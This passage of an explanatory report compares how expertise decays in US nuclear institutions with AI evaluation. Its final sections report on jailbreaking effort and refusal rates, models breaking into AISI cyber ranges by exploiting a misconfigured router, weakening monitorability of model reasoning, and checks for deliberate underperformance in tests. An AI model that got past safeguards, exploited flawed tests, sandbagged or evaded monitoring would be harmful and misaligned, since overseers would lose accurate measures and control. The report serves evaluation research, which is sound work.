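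*Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, treats the episode as reassuring, arguing that the weapons complex recovered Fogbank once it gave the job enough attention. The engineers even came to understand the material better than its original makers. But they could see that something was wrong by checking each batch against its requirements, and designers have no equally direct check on their judgment of a whole warhead while the moratorium lasts.

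### Old designs, changing warheads

The Fogbank case also shows that custodians can face new problems with an old weapon. According to *Shelf Life Guaranteed* (Fishbine, 2003), US warheads were originally meant to last 20 to 25 years, and by 2003 some were already over 35.

The NNSA had a different problem with the B61 bomb, which it refurbished at about the same time as the W76. It planned to reuse a plastic component, then found that the plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better material, but could not make one that held its shape. The conditions came from a 1960s military requirement that the armed forces no longer needed, but Strategic Command did not change it until March 2006. The NNSA then went back to the old plastic, which it no longer made, and took supplies from retired bombs. Although the bomb's design was decades old,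 the NNSA's engineers had been working from outdated knowledge of how the military would use it.

A lack of expertise also weakened oversight of the B61. Air Force officials told GAO that the officer responsible for following the project lacked the technical or managerial knowledge to do so. By the time he warned them that the NNSA had not completed all the agreed tests, most of the testing was over.

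The factories have changed even more than the weapons. Until 1989 the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made up to 2,000 plutonium pits, or warhead cores, a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production*, the United States had made only 29 more for the stockpile by the mid-2010s, when a new law required the NNSA to reach a rate of 80 a year in 2027. Los Alamos has better records for making pits than Y-12 had for making Fogbank. Jason Kritter, who runs the laboratory's weapons data division, says the Rocky Flats teams documented every process in detail and that the records are still useful.

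Los Alamos is also working on the W93, which it describes as the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. Miller says the designs now under consideration differ in some details from those tested before 1992 but stay within a range that the old tests covered well. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) wants inexperienced designers to do more experiments so they can explore new concepts and develop judgment. New designs give them that practice, but the further a design departs from the tested ones, the less designers can learn about it from the old results.

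Designers' tools have changed much faster than the warheads they study. Computing power has increased ten-million-fold over thirty years, doubling about every fifteen months. A physicist hired in 1996 has had to learn several generations of machines and codes, often to study the same warhead.

### Could testing return?

US weapons designers could still get real tests to learn from. On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Department of War (his administration's name for the Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Trump Orders Nuclear Weapons Testing for New Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) pointed out that no other country was then testing them.

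The order had not ended the moratorium by July 2026, when GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) described the United States as still observing it because of a continuing assessment that the country did not need explosive tests. The formal process for deciding on a test also involves the laboratories. Three weeks before Trump's post, the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quoted Beck, a nominee for an NNSA position, as saying that the annual assessment determines whether there is a technical reason for an underground test.

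Supporters of testing doubt that the country could resume it quickly. A National Institute for Public Policy paper (2025) calls for immediate action to restore the ability to conduct a fully instrumented test within two years, the short end of the official range.

Resuming tests would not necessarily restore the old expertise. Miller thinks overconfidence is the main risk at the laboratories, and that a few demonstration tests might make it worse because they would probably succeed. Designers could learn humility from a large programme that tried difficult designs and allowed failures, but he thinks its cost would severely damage the research they now rely on. Gusterson also worried about overconfidence, but Miller has more trust in the annual reviews to catch it.

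### New reactors and their regulators

For civilian regulators, some of the technology is new. Every power reactor operating in the United States today is cooled by ordinary water, and the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have spent decades overseeing reactors of this kind. Companies now want to build reactors cooled by liquid sodium, helium or molten salt. In December 2023 the commission gave Kairos Power a permit to build Hermes, a salt-cooled demonstration reactor in Tennessee. It was the first permit in more than fifty years for a reactor not cooled by water.

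Reviewers who know water-cooled plants can still use general skills, such as analysing how failures combine, but they need new data and computer models to apply them to reactors that use sodium or molten salt. Water in a power reactor is under great pressure, so a broken pipe is one of the main accidents reviewers consider. Sodium can stay near atmospheric pressure, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water. Molten salts raise other questions, including how quickly they corrode metal.

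Some of these designs are new only to the present staff. Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado, ran until 1989, and Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, closed in 1972. Most of the people who regulated them have probably retired. The commission therefore has to recover some old knowledge while it learns about designs that nobody has built.

The commission also has to work faster, because an executive order that Trump signed in May 2025 told it to set an eighteen-month limit for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors. The order called for staff cuts as part of a reorganisation, but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. Staff moved from old plants to new designs would fill posts in those teams before they had learned what they need to know about the designs.

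### Losing staff while the subject stays the same

The Energy Department's cleanup office oversees the treatment of radioactive waste and contaminated soil and buildings, one of the most stable subjects in the nuclear field. Yet its federal staff fell by a third between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, from 1,272 to 856, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). That left 45% of posts vacant, compared with the 17% GAO had reported in 2024.

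The losses came mostly from a government-wide decision to shrink the workforce. Of the 409 people who left in fiscal 2025, 312 took deferred resignation, a scheme that let federal employees resign and keep their pay for several months. Nearly half of those who left had worked in occupations the office considered critical to its mission. Fourteen nuclear engineers left that year and 19 remained, while 23 nuclear engineering posts were vacant. More departures are likely, since 35% of the remaining staff will be eligible to retire by 2030.

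The vacancy rate depends on the office's 2023 estimate that it needed 1,515 people. In March 2026 officials were reassessing that number, and a lower estimate would reduce the number of vacancies without any hiring. They did not plan to reduce the workload to match. In 2024, before most of these people left, GAO had already linked understaffing and poor workforce management to delays, extra costs and workplace accidents.

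The NNSA has trouble filling oversight posts too. Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* (2025) reports that fewer than 1,900 federal employees oversaw more than 60,000 contractors, and that the agency struggled to fill crucial safety roles, including those overseeing work inside contractor-run buildings.

The weapons laboratories have plenty of work, but the NNSA has not established how many more scientists and engineers they will need. In 2024 it drew up a plan for research facilities up to 2045, which included 46 investments. It also asked contractors how much more they would need to spend on scientific and technical staff. They estimated $1.2 billion a year, more than the agency had expected to spend on staff, programmes and buildings together. Officials considered the estimates unreliable, and GAO found that the laboratories had different ideas of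 what to count. With the facilities plan due soon, the NNSA set the workforce question aside. After GAO recommended a full analysis, the agency outlined steps for doing one.

The buildings matter for keeping experts because they hold the equipment people practise on. The laser at Livermore is nearly 20 years old, and Sandia's Z machine, which produces extreme conditions with pulses of electricity, is nearly 30. Both need repairs to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that the NNSA's major construction projects under way had together run $4.8 billion over budget and 30 years behind schedule by June 2025, up from $2.1 billion and 9 years in 2023. Two buildings at Y-12 accounted for about 80% of the extra cost.

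### Which nuclear jobs stand still

The cleanup office's subject is the closest to static. Its experts could use much of what they know for decades if the government kept employing them. Warhead designers' knowledge of old tests also stays useful, and it has become more valuable because nobody can add to the record. But their computer skills go out of date, and they face new questions as parts age and designs begin to change.

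Production changes much more than the word "stockpile" suggests. A factory may have to make the same part with different equipment and under different safety rules, after people have forgotten why the old method worked. Y-12's engineers, for example, had to learn more about Fogbank because the warhead was supposed to stay the same.

Regulators who license new reactors have the least static job of all, and the one most like AI evaluation, because they must judge designs that nobody has operated. But they have much more time to learn than AI evaluators do. Even an eighteen-month limit gives them longer with one reactor than AI evaluators usually get before the next frontier model is released.

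## Two ways to lose expertise: people leave, and knowledge goes out of date

The Energy Department's cleanup office lost a third of its federal staff in two years, while its subject hardly changed. An AI evaluation team could lose as much expertise without any resignations if new models made a third of its members' knowledge useless.

The departure rate, a, is the share of an institution's experts who leave each year. The obsolescence rate, d, is the yearly rate at which an expert's knowledge stops applying to the job. Better pay may lower a but does not affect d, because the two losses have different causes.

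### What factories forget

Economists have mostly studied the loss of expertise in factories, where they can see it in the cost of the product. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that an aircraft took about 20% less labour and material each time a manufacturer doubled the total number it had built. In Wright's learning curve, a plane built ten years ago adds as much to the manufacturer's expertise as one built last month.

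In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in a study of American wartime shipyards. They supposed that a yard kept only a fraction of its experience from one month to the next, and estimated that fraction from production records. Their estimate was well below one, so a yard had to keep building ships to maintain its skill. Economists call this loss organizational forgetting.

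In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard applied the same method to the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labor, about a sixth of what the first had taken, but then the hours went up again. Demand for airliners was erratic, and Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Manufacturers tend to lay off workers in a slump and often can't get the same people back.

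Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from each month to the next, so 61% remained after a year. This loss was much slower than Argote and her colleagues had found, but still large. The union contract probably increased the loss. Senior workers had first claim on vacancies and could displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so filling one post could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

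Little of this loss came from advancing technology, because Lockheed hardly changed its process once production was under way. Executives told Benkard that they avoided even changes meant to improve efficiency, since these upset workers' routines. When Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, however, only about 70% of the production tasks carried over, so even this modest redesign made some experience less useful.

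Other economists think these estimates are too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to National Archives records and found that the shipyards had forgotten much less than earlier work suggested, and perhaps nothing. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that studies of aircraft production mistook other problems for forgetting. Two of them had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, which made the MD-80 airliner. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, explains that most of the rise in the MD-80's costs came from strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes. The same factors also left forgetting a smaller role in the L-1011's costs.

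Benkard had already checked whether a 1977 strike explained Lockheed's problems and found that it did not. Parts shortages are harder to rule out, because his critics had no Lockheed data on them and used a substitute measure. The true loss at Lockheed may well have been smaller than 39% a year. But forgetting also occurs outside shipyards and aircraft plants. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and finds that forgetting affected quality gains.

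### Leaving and getting rusty

Factory records show that a company has become less productive, but not whether its experienced workers left, or stayed and became less skilled. Argote and her colleagues found that hiring and firing had no significant effect on productivity, and Benkard could not follow individual workers.

In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) studied ambulance companies in Mississippi, where state records showed which paramedic had answered each emergency call since 1991. They measured how long crews took on about 140,000 calls to injured people between 2001 and 2005, and could use the records to relate those times to the experience of each company's present and former paramedics.

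The companies kept only about a quarter of their experience after a year. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of this loss to turnover and the rest to the fading skills of people who remained. From one quarter to the next, a company kept 77% of the experience of a paramedic who stayed, but 37% of the experience of one who left.

Practice can restore a skill that has faded from disuse, but it cannot make an obsolete skill useful again. A paramedic who has not treated a gunshot wound for months, for example, may be slower at it even though the right treatment has not changed. For a warhead designer whose field is not changing, disuse is a greater danger than obsolescence, and the experiments and annual assessments of stockpile stewardship serve partly to keep designers in practice.

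Measures that help retain staff can also let their skills fade. David and Brachet point out that flexible schedules may persuade paramedics to stay but allow longer gaps between calls, while strict schedules keep skills fresh but may drive people away.

They also argue that technological change should make turnover less harmful, because the experience of the people who leave would become obsolete anyway. This idea bears directly on AI oversight, but they did not test it. Their ambulance data could not show how quickly knowledge goes out of date when a job is changing.

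### Experience in jobs that keep changing

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, measured how much jobs changed by comparing about 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which listed 15,003 different skills. They counted a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements listed it in 2019 and it either had not existed in 2007 or had become at least twenty times as common since. They counted a skill as obsolete if at least 1,000 advertisements listed it in 2007 and it had since vanished or become at most a fifth as common. They compared advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, so that a change in who was advertising would not look like a change in the work.

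By 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law. About 16% of the computing and mathematical advertisements from 2007 asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, a program for making web animations.

Experienced workers in computing and engineering had to keep up with new skills as much as beginners did. About 41% of job advertisements in these fields asked for a new skill, both at entry level and for jobs requiring more than twelve years' experience. In other occupations, advertisements for experienced workers were less likely than entry-level ones to ask for a new skill.

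In Deming and Noray's model, a worker's pay depends on the skills she learned at school and has learned since, but each year a share of those skills becomes obsolete, equal to the share of the job's tasks that are new. Suppose she starts with 1 unit of skill and adds 0.1 a year. After ten years she has 2 units if the tasks stay the same, but only 1.2 if 5% of them change every year. A colleague who learns twice as fast would be 1 unit ahead of her in the unchanging job but only 0.6 ahead in the changing one. Fast learners therefore have the most to gain by moving to work that changes slowly.

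American graduates' earnings fit the model. Deming and Noray compared subjects that lead to fast-changing jobs, such as computer science, with broader ones such as biology or history. Graduates in the first group earned about 30% more at age 24 and 20% more at 50. Pay rose with age in every field. Computer scientists kept earning more than most other graduates, but experience added less to their pay.

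Many computer science and engineering graduates also left those fields. At 26, 59% worked in computing or engineering, but by 50 only 41% did. Most of the decline came from people moving into management outside those fields. Graduates who scored higher on an aptitude test left earlier. Those who scored one standard deviation above average were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average to work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at 23, but only 1.6 points more likely at 34.

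Obsolescence may not be the only reason. Good engineers get promoted, and Deming and Noray accept that differences in career ladders explain part of the pattern. But their evidence from old newspaper advertisements shows that technical jobs changed faster in the 1980s, when personal computers arrived, and more slowly in the 1990s. They also found that the extra pay technical workers in their mid-twenties received, relative to older ones, rose from almost nothing in the late 1970s to 24% in the mid-1980s, then fell to 8% by the late 1990s. Career ladders are a weaker explanation for this rise and fall, since they are unlikely to have changed so closely in step with the technology.

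Pay is only a rough guide to what people know, and a skill can become obsolete without harming the people who had it. Deming and Noray cite a study of Flash programmers after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. Demand for the programmers soon collapsed, but their wages did not suffer, because they quickly learned other skills.

### Putting both losses in one formula

A simple model can show how departures and obsolescence interact. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published result.

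Let K be the average share of the currently needed knowledge that an institution's staff hold. If K is 1, everyone knows everything the job now requires. Three things change K over a year:

- Staff learn. The learning rate, written l, is the yearly rate at which an expert closes the gap between what they know and what the job now requires. The gap is 1 − K, so learning adds l(1 − K).
- Knowledge goes out of date, which removes dK.
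- People leave, and the institution replaces them. Each leaver takes the average amount of knowledge, K, and each recruit brings k0, the share of the needed knowledge that a recruit already has on arrival. Turnover therefore removes a(K − k0), or adds to K if the recruits know more than the leavers.

Putting these together gives:

change in K = l(1 − K) − dK − a(K − k0)

In a steady state the gains and losses cancel out, so the change is zero. Moving every term that contains K to one side gives l + a·k0 = (l + d + a)K, and therefore:

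**K = (l + a·k0) / (l + d + a)**

A learning rate of 0.3 roughly fits the five to ten years it takes to train a weapons designer. Someone who starts with nothing and closes 30% of the remaining gap each year knows 83% of the job after five years and 97% after ten.

Suppose an institution cuts departures from 15% of its experts a year to 5%. The table shows how much the staff know before and after the cut, with l held at 0.3.

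| Case | K when 15% leave each year | K when 5% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Static subject, recruits know nothing (d = 0, k0 = 0) | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Fast-changing subject, recruits know nothing (d = 0.5, k0 = 0) | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Fast-changing subject, well-informed recruits (d = 0.5, k0 = 0.8) | 0.44 | 0.40 |

When the subject is static, expertise is lost only when people leave. Cutting departures raises K from 0.3/0.45 to 0.3/0.35, so the staff know 29% more. In the fast-changing subject, the same cut raises K by only 12%, from a much lower level, because much of what the retained staff knew has gone out of date.

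Long service also adds less expertise in that subject. The expertise of someone who never leaves levels off at l/(l + d), or 0.375, and gets close to that within about two years. Further years add almost nothing, much as experience adds less to pay in the fast-changing jobs Deming and Noray studied.

In a fast-changing subject, faster learning raises K more than lower turnover does. If the institution leaves departures at 15% and doubles the learning rate to 0.6, K in that subject rises from 0.32 to 0.48, a far larger gain than the retention effort achieved. In the static subject, the same change raises K from 0.67 to 0.80, a smaller gain than retention achieved. Doubling the speed at which people learn may cost much more than persuading them to stay, so these figures don't settle how to spend a budget.

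### When turnover helps

In the last row of the table, lower turnover makes the institution less knowledgeable because it brings in fewer recruits. Recruits arrive with 0.8 of the knowledge the job requires, about twice as much as the average employee has.

To find out when this happens, start with an institution that nobody leaves. Its K is l/(l + d). The full formula is a weighted average of that figure and k0, in which l/(l + d) has a weight of l + d and k0 has a weight of a. Raising the departure rate therefore pulls K towards whatever recruits know. Turnover helps when:

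**k0 > l / (l + d)**

If d is zero, the right-hand side equals 1. Recruits can't have more than 100% of the needed knowledge, so turnover can never help in a static subject. If l is 0.3 and d is 0.5, turnover helps when recruits arrive with more than 37.5% of the needed knowledge.

Recruits soon lose their lead. Someone who starts at 0.8 falls to 0.46 after one year and 0.39 after two, because they now learn at the institution's pace while their knowledge goes out of date like everyone else's. The benefit lasts only as long as the institution keeps hiring from places where experts learn faster than its own staff do.

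Weapons laboratories have almost no outside supply of experienced designers. A physics doctorate is useful preparation, but designers develop their judgment through classified work that universities don't teach and ordinary companies don't do. When a senior designer leaves, the laboratory has to train a replacement.

AI overseers may be able to hire people who already know much of the job. Company researchers work with the newest models every day, sometimes before a government evaluator has seen them. Outsiders can practise with some of the evaluators' tools, such as the British institute's Inspect software. A researcher who has just left a frontier company could know more about current models than the evaluator they replace, but a capable official from another department would not. k0 therefore depends heavily on whom the institution can attract, and 0.8 is probably optimistic for most recruits.

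The idea that turnover can help in a changing world goes back at least to March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March simulated an organisation of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 features of the world. The organisation also had a code, the set of beliefs contained in its rules and procedures. People learned from the code, and the code was updated using the beliefs of people who were more accurate than it was.

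March then made the simulated world change at random. When nobody left, everyone gradually came to agree with the code, so no differing beliefs were left to update it. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell until it was no better than chance. When a tenth of the staff left in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. A later simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, added more features of real organisations and also found that low levels of turnover were beneficial.

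March's recruits helped for a different reason from the recruits in the table. On average they knew less than the people they replaced, but some of them disagreed with the code and were right. An institution might therefore benefit from some turnover even when k0 is below the threshold. However, the benefit in March's model was mainly to the organisation's shared beliefs, and turnover tended to reduce the average individual's knowledge, which is what K measures.

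### How far to trust the formula

The values of l, d and k0 in these examples are assumptions, and the results depend on them. A d of 0.5 is extreme for ordinary technical work. In Deming and Noray's figures, 16% of computing job advertisements listed at least one skill that was obsolete twelve years later, and a typical advertisement listed nine skills. These figures don't convert directly into a yearly rate, but they suggest one much lower than 0.5. If d were 0.1 and recruits knew nothing, cutting departures from 15% to 5% would raise K from 0.55 to 0.67, so retention would still be well worth the effort. Turnover would then help only if recruits arrived with more than 0.75 of the needed knowledge.

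K is also an average, so it doesn't measure how many people there are. The formula assumes that the institution immediately replaces everyone who leaves. But the cleanup office ended up with more nuclear engineering positions vacant than filled, and the remaining engineers can't also do the work of the missing ones, however much they know.

If the best people are the most likely to leave, as in Deming and Noray's data, turnover does more harm than the formula implies. If leavers know twice as much as the average employee, the threshold doubles from 0.375 to 0.75, and recruits with a k0 of 0.8 are only just above it.

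The learning rate in the formula also does not depend on who leaves. Weapons designers learn largely from senior colleagues, so a laboratory that loses its senior designers will probably train junior ones more slowly. That makes departures even more damaging in the static case.

Institutional memory reduces the loss when people leave. The formula assumes that a leaver's knowledge disappears the day they leave, but even the ambulance companies kept more than a third of it into the next quarter. During the strikes that Kleiner and his colleagues studied, supervisors and managers took over production-line work, and costs rose only slightly before returning to normal. Records, software and procedures can preserve explicit knowledge for much longer, though they can also go out of date.

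The most serious simplification is treating knowledge as a single quantity. Any real job needs both knowledge that lasts and knowledge that goes out of date, and recruits may bring plenty of one and none of the other. Suppose half of the knowledge an institution needs is permanent but unavailable outside (the first row of the table), and the other half goes out of date but is easy to hire (the last row). Cutting departures from 15% to 5% then raises the overall K from 0.55 to 0.63, because the staff lose a little up-to-date knowledge and gain much more lasting knowledge.

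With these numbers, retention is the better choice when the lasting, hard-to-hire part makes up more than about 18% of what the job requires. An AI institute could therefore have good reason to keep its staff even if it works at a fast-moving frontier and recruits excellent people from industry.

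## What goes out of date in AI oversight, and what lasts

Whether it is worth keeping AI evaluators for many years depends on how much of their knowledge lasts, and nobody has measured this directly. Deming and Noray's method requires millions of job advertisements, and AI evaluation is too small and new an occupation to have that many. But evaluators publish results with dates, which show when a finding stopped being true, when a test became too easy and how long a piece of software stayed in use.

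An overseer needs at least eight kinds of knowledge. The lifespans in the table are rough judgments based on the published record, which covers only about three years.

| What an overseer knows | Example | How long it probably lasts |
|---|---|---|
| What current models can do | The longest hacking task a model can finish alone | Months |
| Which tests still separate models | Whether a cyber range is hard enough | Months, occasionally a year or two |
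| How to draw out a model's full ability | Which settings to switch on | Months for the settings, years for the procedure |
| Which safeguards hold | Which prompts get past a model's refusals | About one generation of models |
| Which signs of misbehaviour to trust | Whether a model's written reasoning reveals its plans | Perhaps a year or two |
| How to design and analyse an experiment | How many runs a conclusion needs | Decades |
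| How harm would come about | The steps an attacker takes through a network | Years |
| How governments and companies work | Who can arrange early access to a model | Years, unless policy changes |

### Facts about current models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, runs the models on all the tasks, and works out the length at which a model still succeeds, say, 80% of the time. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

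The doubling time of eight months in AISI's December 2025 report was an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. The later figure of 4.7 months covers the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It excludes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models that exceeded the trend in spring 2026. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

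Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates from data published by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, which brought in ten security professionals for comparison, puts the doubling time for cyber tasks at 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Lyptus used METR's method, and METR and AISI tested mostly the same models.

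With a doubling time of 4.7 months, an evaluator who came back from six months' leave would remember a limit that was too low by a factor of about 2.4. She could correct it in an hour by reading the latest results. Facts about models go out of date quickly, but they are explicit knowledge and easy to replace, so both the obsolescence rate and the learning rate are high.

Replacing a test that has become too easy takes much more work. Only six of the tasks behind AISI's estimates take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Without the 2.5 million limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a result. The limit keeps new results comparable with old ones,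 but it understates what the models can do.

The private evaluator Irregular had the same problem with its short, single-skill challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, but its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached 94%. Challenges in evading detection left much more room for improvement, but the two models still scored about the same, at 52% and 51%.

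### How long a cyber range lasts

AISI's first two cyber ranges imitated small company networks with nobody defending them, and gave the model a foothold inside from the start. The easier one, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack. Early in 2026 AISI published results for seven models on the two ranges. At most two months later, in April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. By May a newer version of the same model had also completed the harder range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

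A test can still be useful after a model first passes it. The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, so in May evaluators could still use the range to see which of the two was stronger. They would have learned less if every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, never had this useful middle period, in which the strongest available model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The security company SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

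The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI told the model to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems and gave it no further help.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions, besides the models' disabled safeguards, that made this easier than attacking a well-defended company. Software on the machines blocked some attacks automatically, but no security team, human or AI, responded to them. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well inside its simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security patches. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

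AISI also set up a router wrongly, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. A corrected range might have lasted longer, though nobody knows by how much.

Zero Energy is still somewhat useful to evaluators. Its pass rate no longer separates the two Astra models, but their speed and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI could also repair the router and add defenders. In May it was already planning to add active defences to its ranges.

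A cyber range that is too easy for the best closed models may still be useful for several months for testing leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that these open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so this extra period of use is getting shorter.

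The doubling times give a rough idea of how far ahead evaluators have to aim. If evaluators take five months to build a test and want it to stay hard for a year afterwards, they have to allow for 17 months of improvement in models. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow by a factor of 2^(17/4.7), or about 12, over that period. With a doubling time of eight months, it would grow by a factor of 4.4.

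So the evaluators should start with tasks about 12 times as long as the best current models can manage. Every model would fail at first, and the evaluators would learn little until models began to complete some of the tasks. Comparing the models with people would also be slow, because a task 12 times as long as the longest in AISI's set would take an expert 144 hours, more than three working weeks.

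### Getting a model to show what it can do

AI has also become good at puzzle games surprisingly quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard test setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

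The two setups differ in what the model can remember. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions so it can reuse earlier work. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the earlier Astra model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The nearly perfect score on the adapted setup came only about half a year after the benchmark's launch. In November, the best models still had room to improve on the standard setup.

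OpenAI's staff had already reported in July 2026 how much these settings mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled them, because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long sessions were condensed.

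OpenAI had an interest in a setup that made its model look better. The standard setup is also fairer for ranking models from different companies, since all run under the same conditions. But a safety evaluator wants to know what a model could do for a skilled user, who would switch on any setting that helped. An evaluator who did not know about these two settings could have underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol threefold.

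The settings may matter for only a generation or two of models, but the habit of checking whether a poor result comes from the setup should remain useful for much longer. AISI published a step-by-step protocol for such experiments in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's discovery.

Some of the skills used to draw out a model's abilities may already have lost value. Engineers build scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools or break a job into steps. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success rates on one software benchmark by almost 40% over a basic setup. By December 2025 AISI saw signs that the advantage was shrinking. It could not tell whether better models needed less help, or whether the benchmark had become too easy and scaffold builders had fallen behind.

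ARC Prize is on its third benchmark and believes that benchmarks must advance along with AI. The best entry in its 2026 contest scored 91.25% on its second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. Four teams passed 85%, which ended a contest format that began in 2024.

Evaluators can sometimes keep a benchmark useful by replacing its contents. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The test's method was still useful after its original questions had stopped being so. The drop may be partly because the model had seen the older flaws in its training data, in which case the 100% was never a good measure of its skill.

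### Safeguards and warning signs

Knowledge of how to get past a model's safeguards can go out of date with the next release. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected one (make it give help it should refuse). The difference applied only to certain kinds of malicious request, and the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

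In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, so about four in five of the attacks that worked on Sol fail on Astra.

Old attacks are still worth keeping. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing against new models to check that old weaknesses have not come back. These tests can't show that a model would resist an attack nobody has tried yet, so a method for generating new attacks may be more useful than a collection of old ones. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

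Evaluators also have to know which signs of misbehaviour they can rely on. Many read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming less dependable evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that several of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

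Reassuring findings can go out of date too. In December 2025, AISI had no evidence that models deliberately underperformed in tests unless researchers prompted them to. An evaluator who was taught this finding would have to check it again with each new model.

### What has outlasted the models

AISI's testing software, Inspect, is the best evidence that some of the work lasts. AISI released it publicly in April 2024 and was still building on it in June 2026, when it published more of the software behind its evaluations. In those 26 months, the best models went from struggling with beginners' cyber tasks to taking over simulated company networks. Someone who learned Inspect in 2024 could have used that knowledge to test several generations of models.

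Inspect lasted partly because engineers kept adding to it. The first version helped evaluators write prompts, give models tools and grade their answers. AISI added a toolkit for safely containing AI agents in August 2025, and in early 2026 it explained how to use another tool, Inspect Scout, to analyse records of agents' runs. An engineer who knew only the original version would lack much of what an evaluator now needs, but would have far less to learn than someone starting from nothing.

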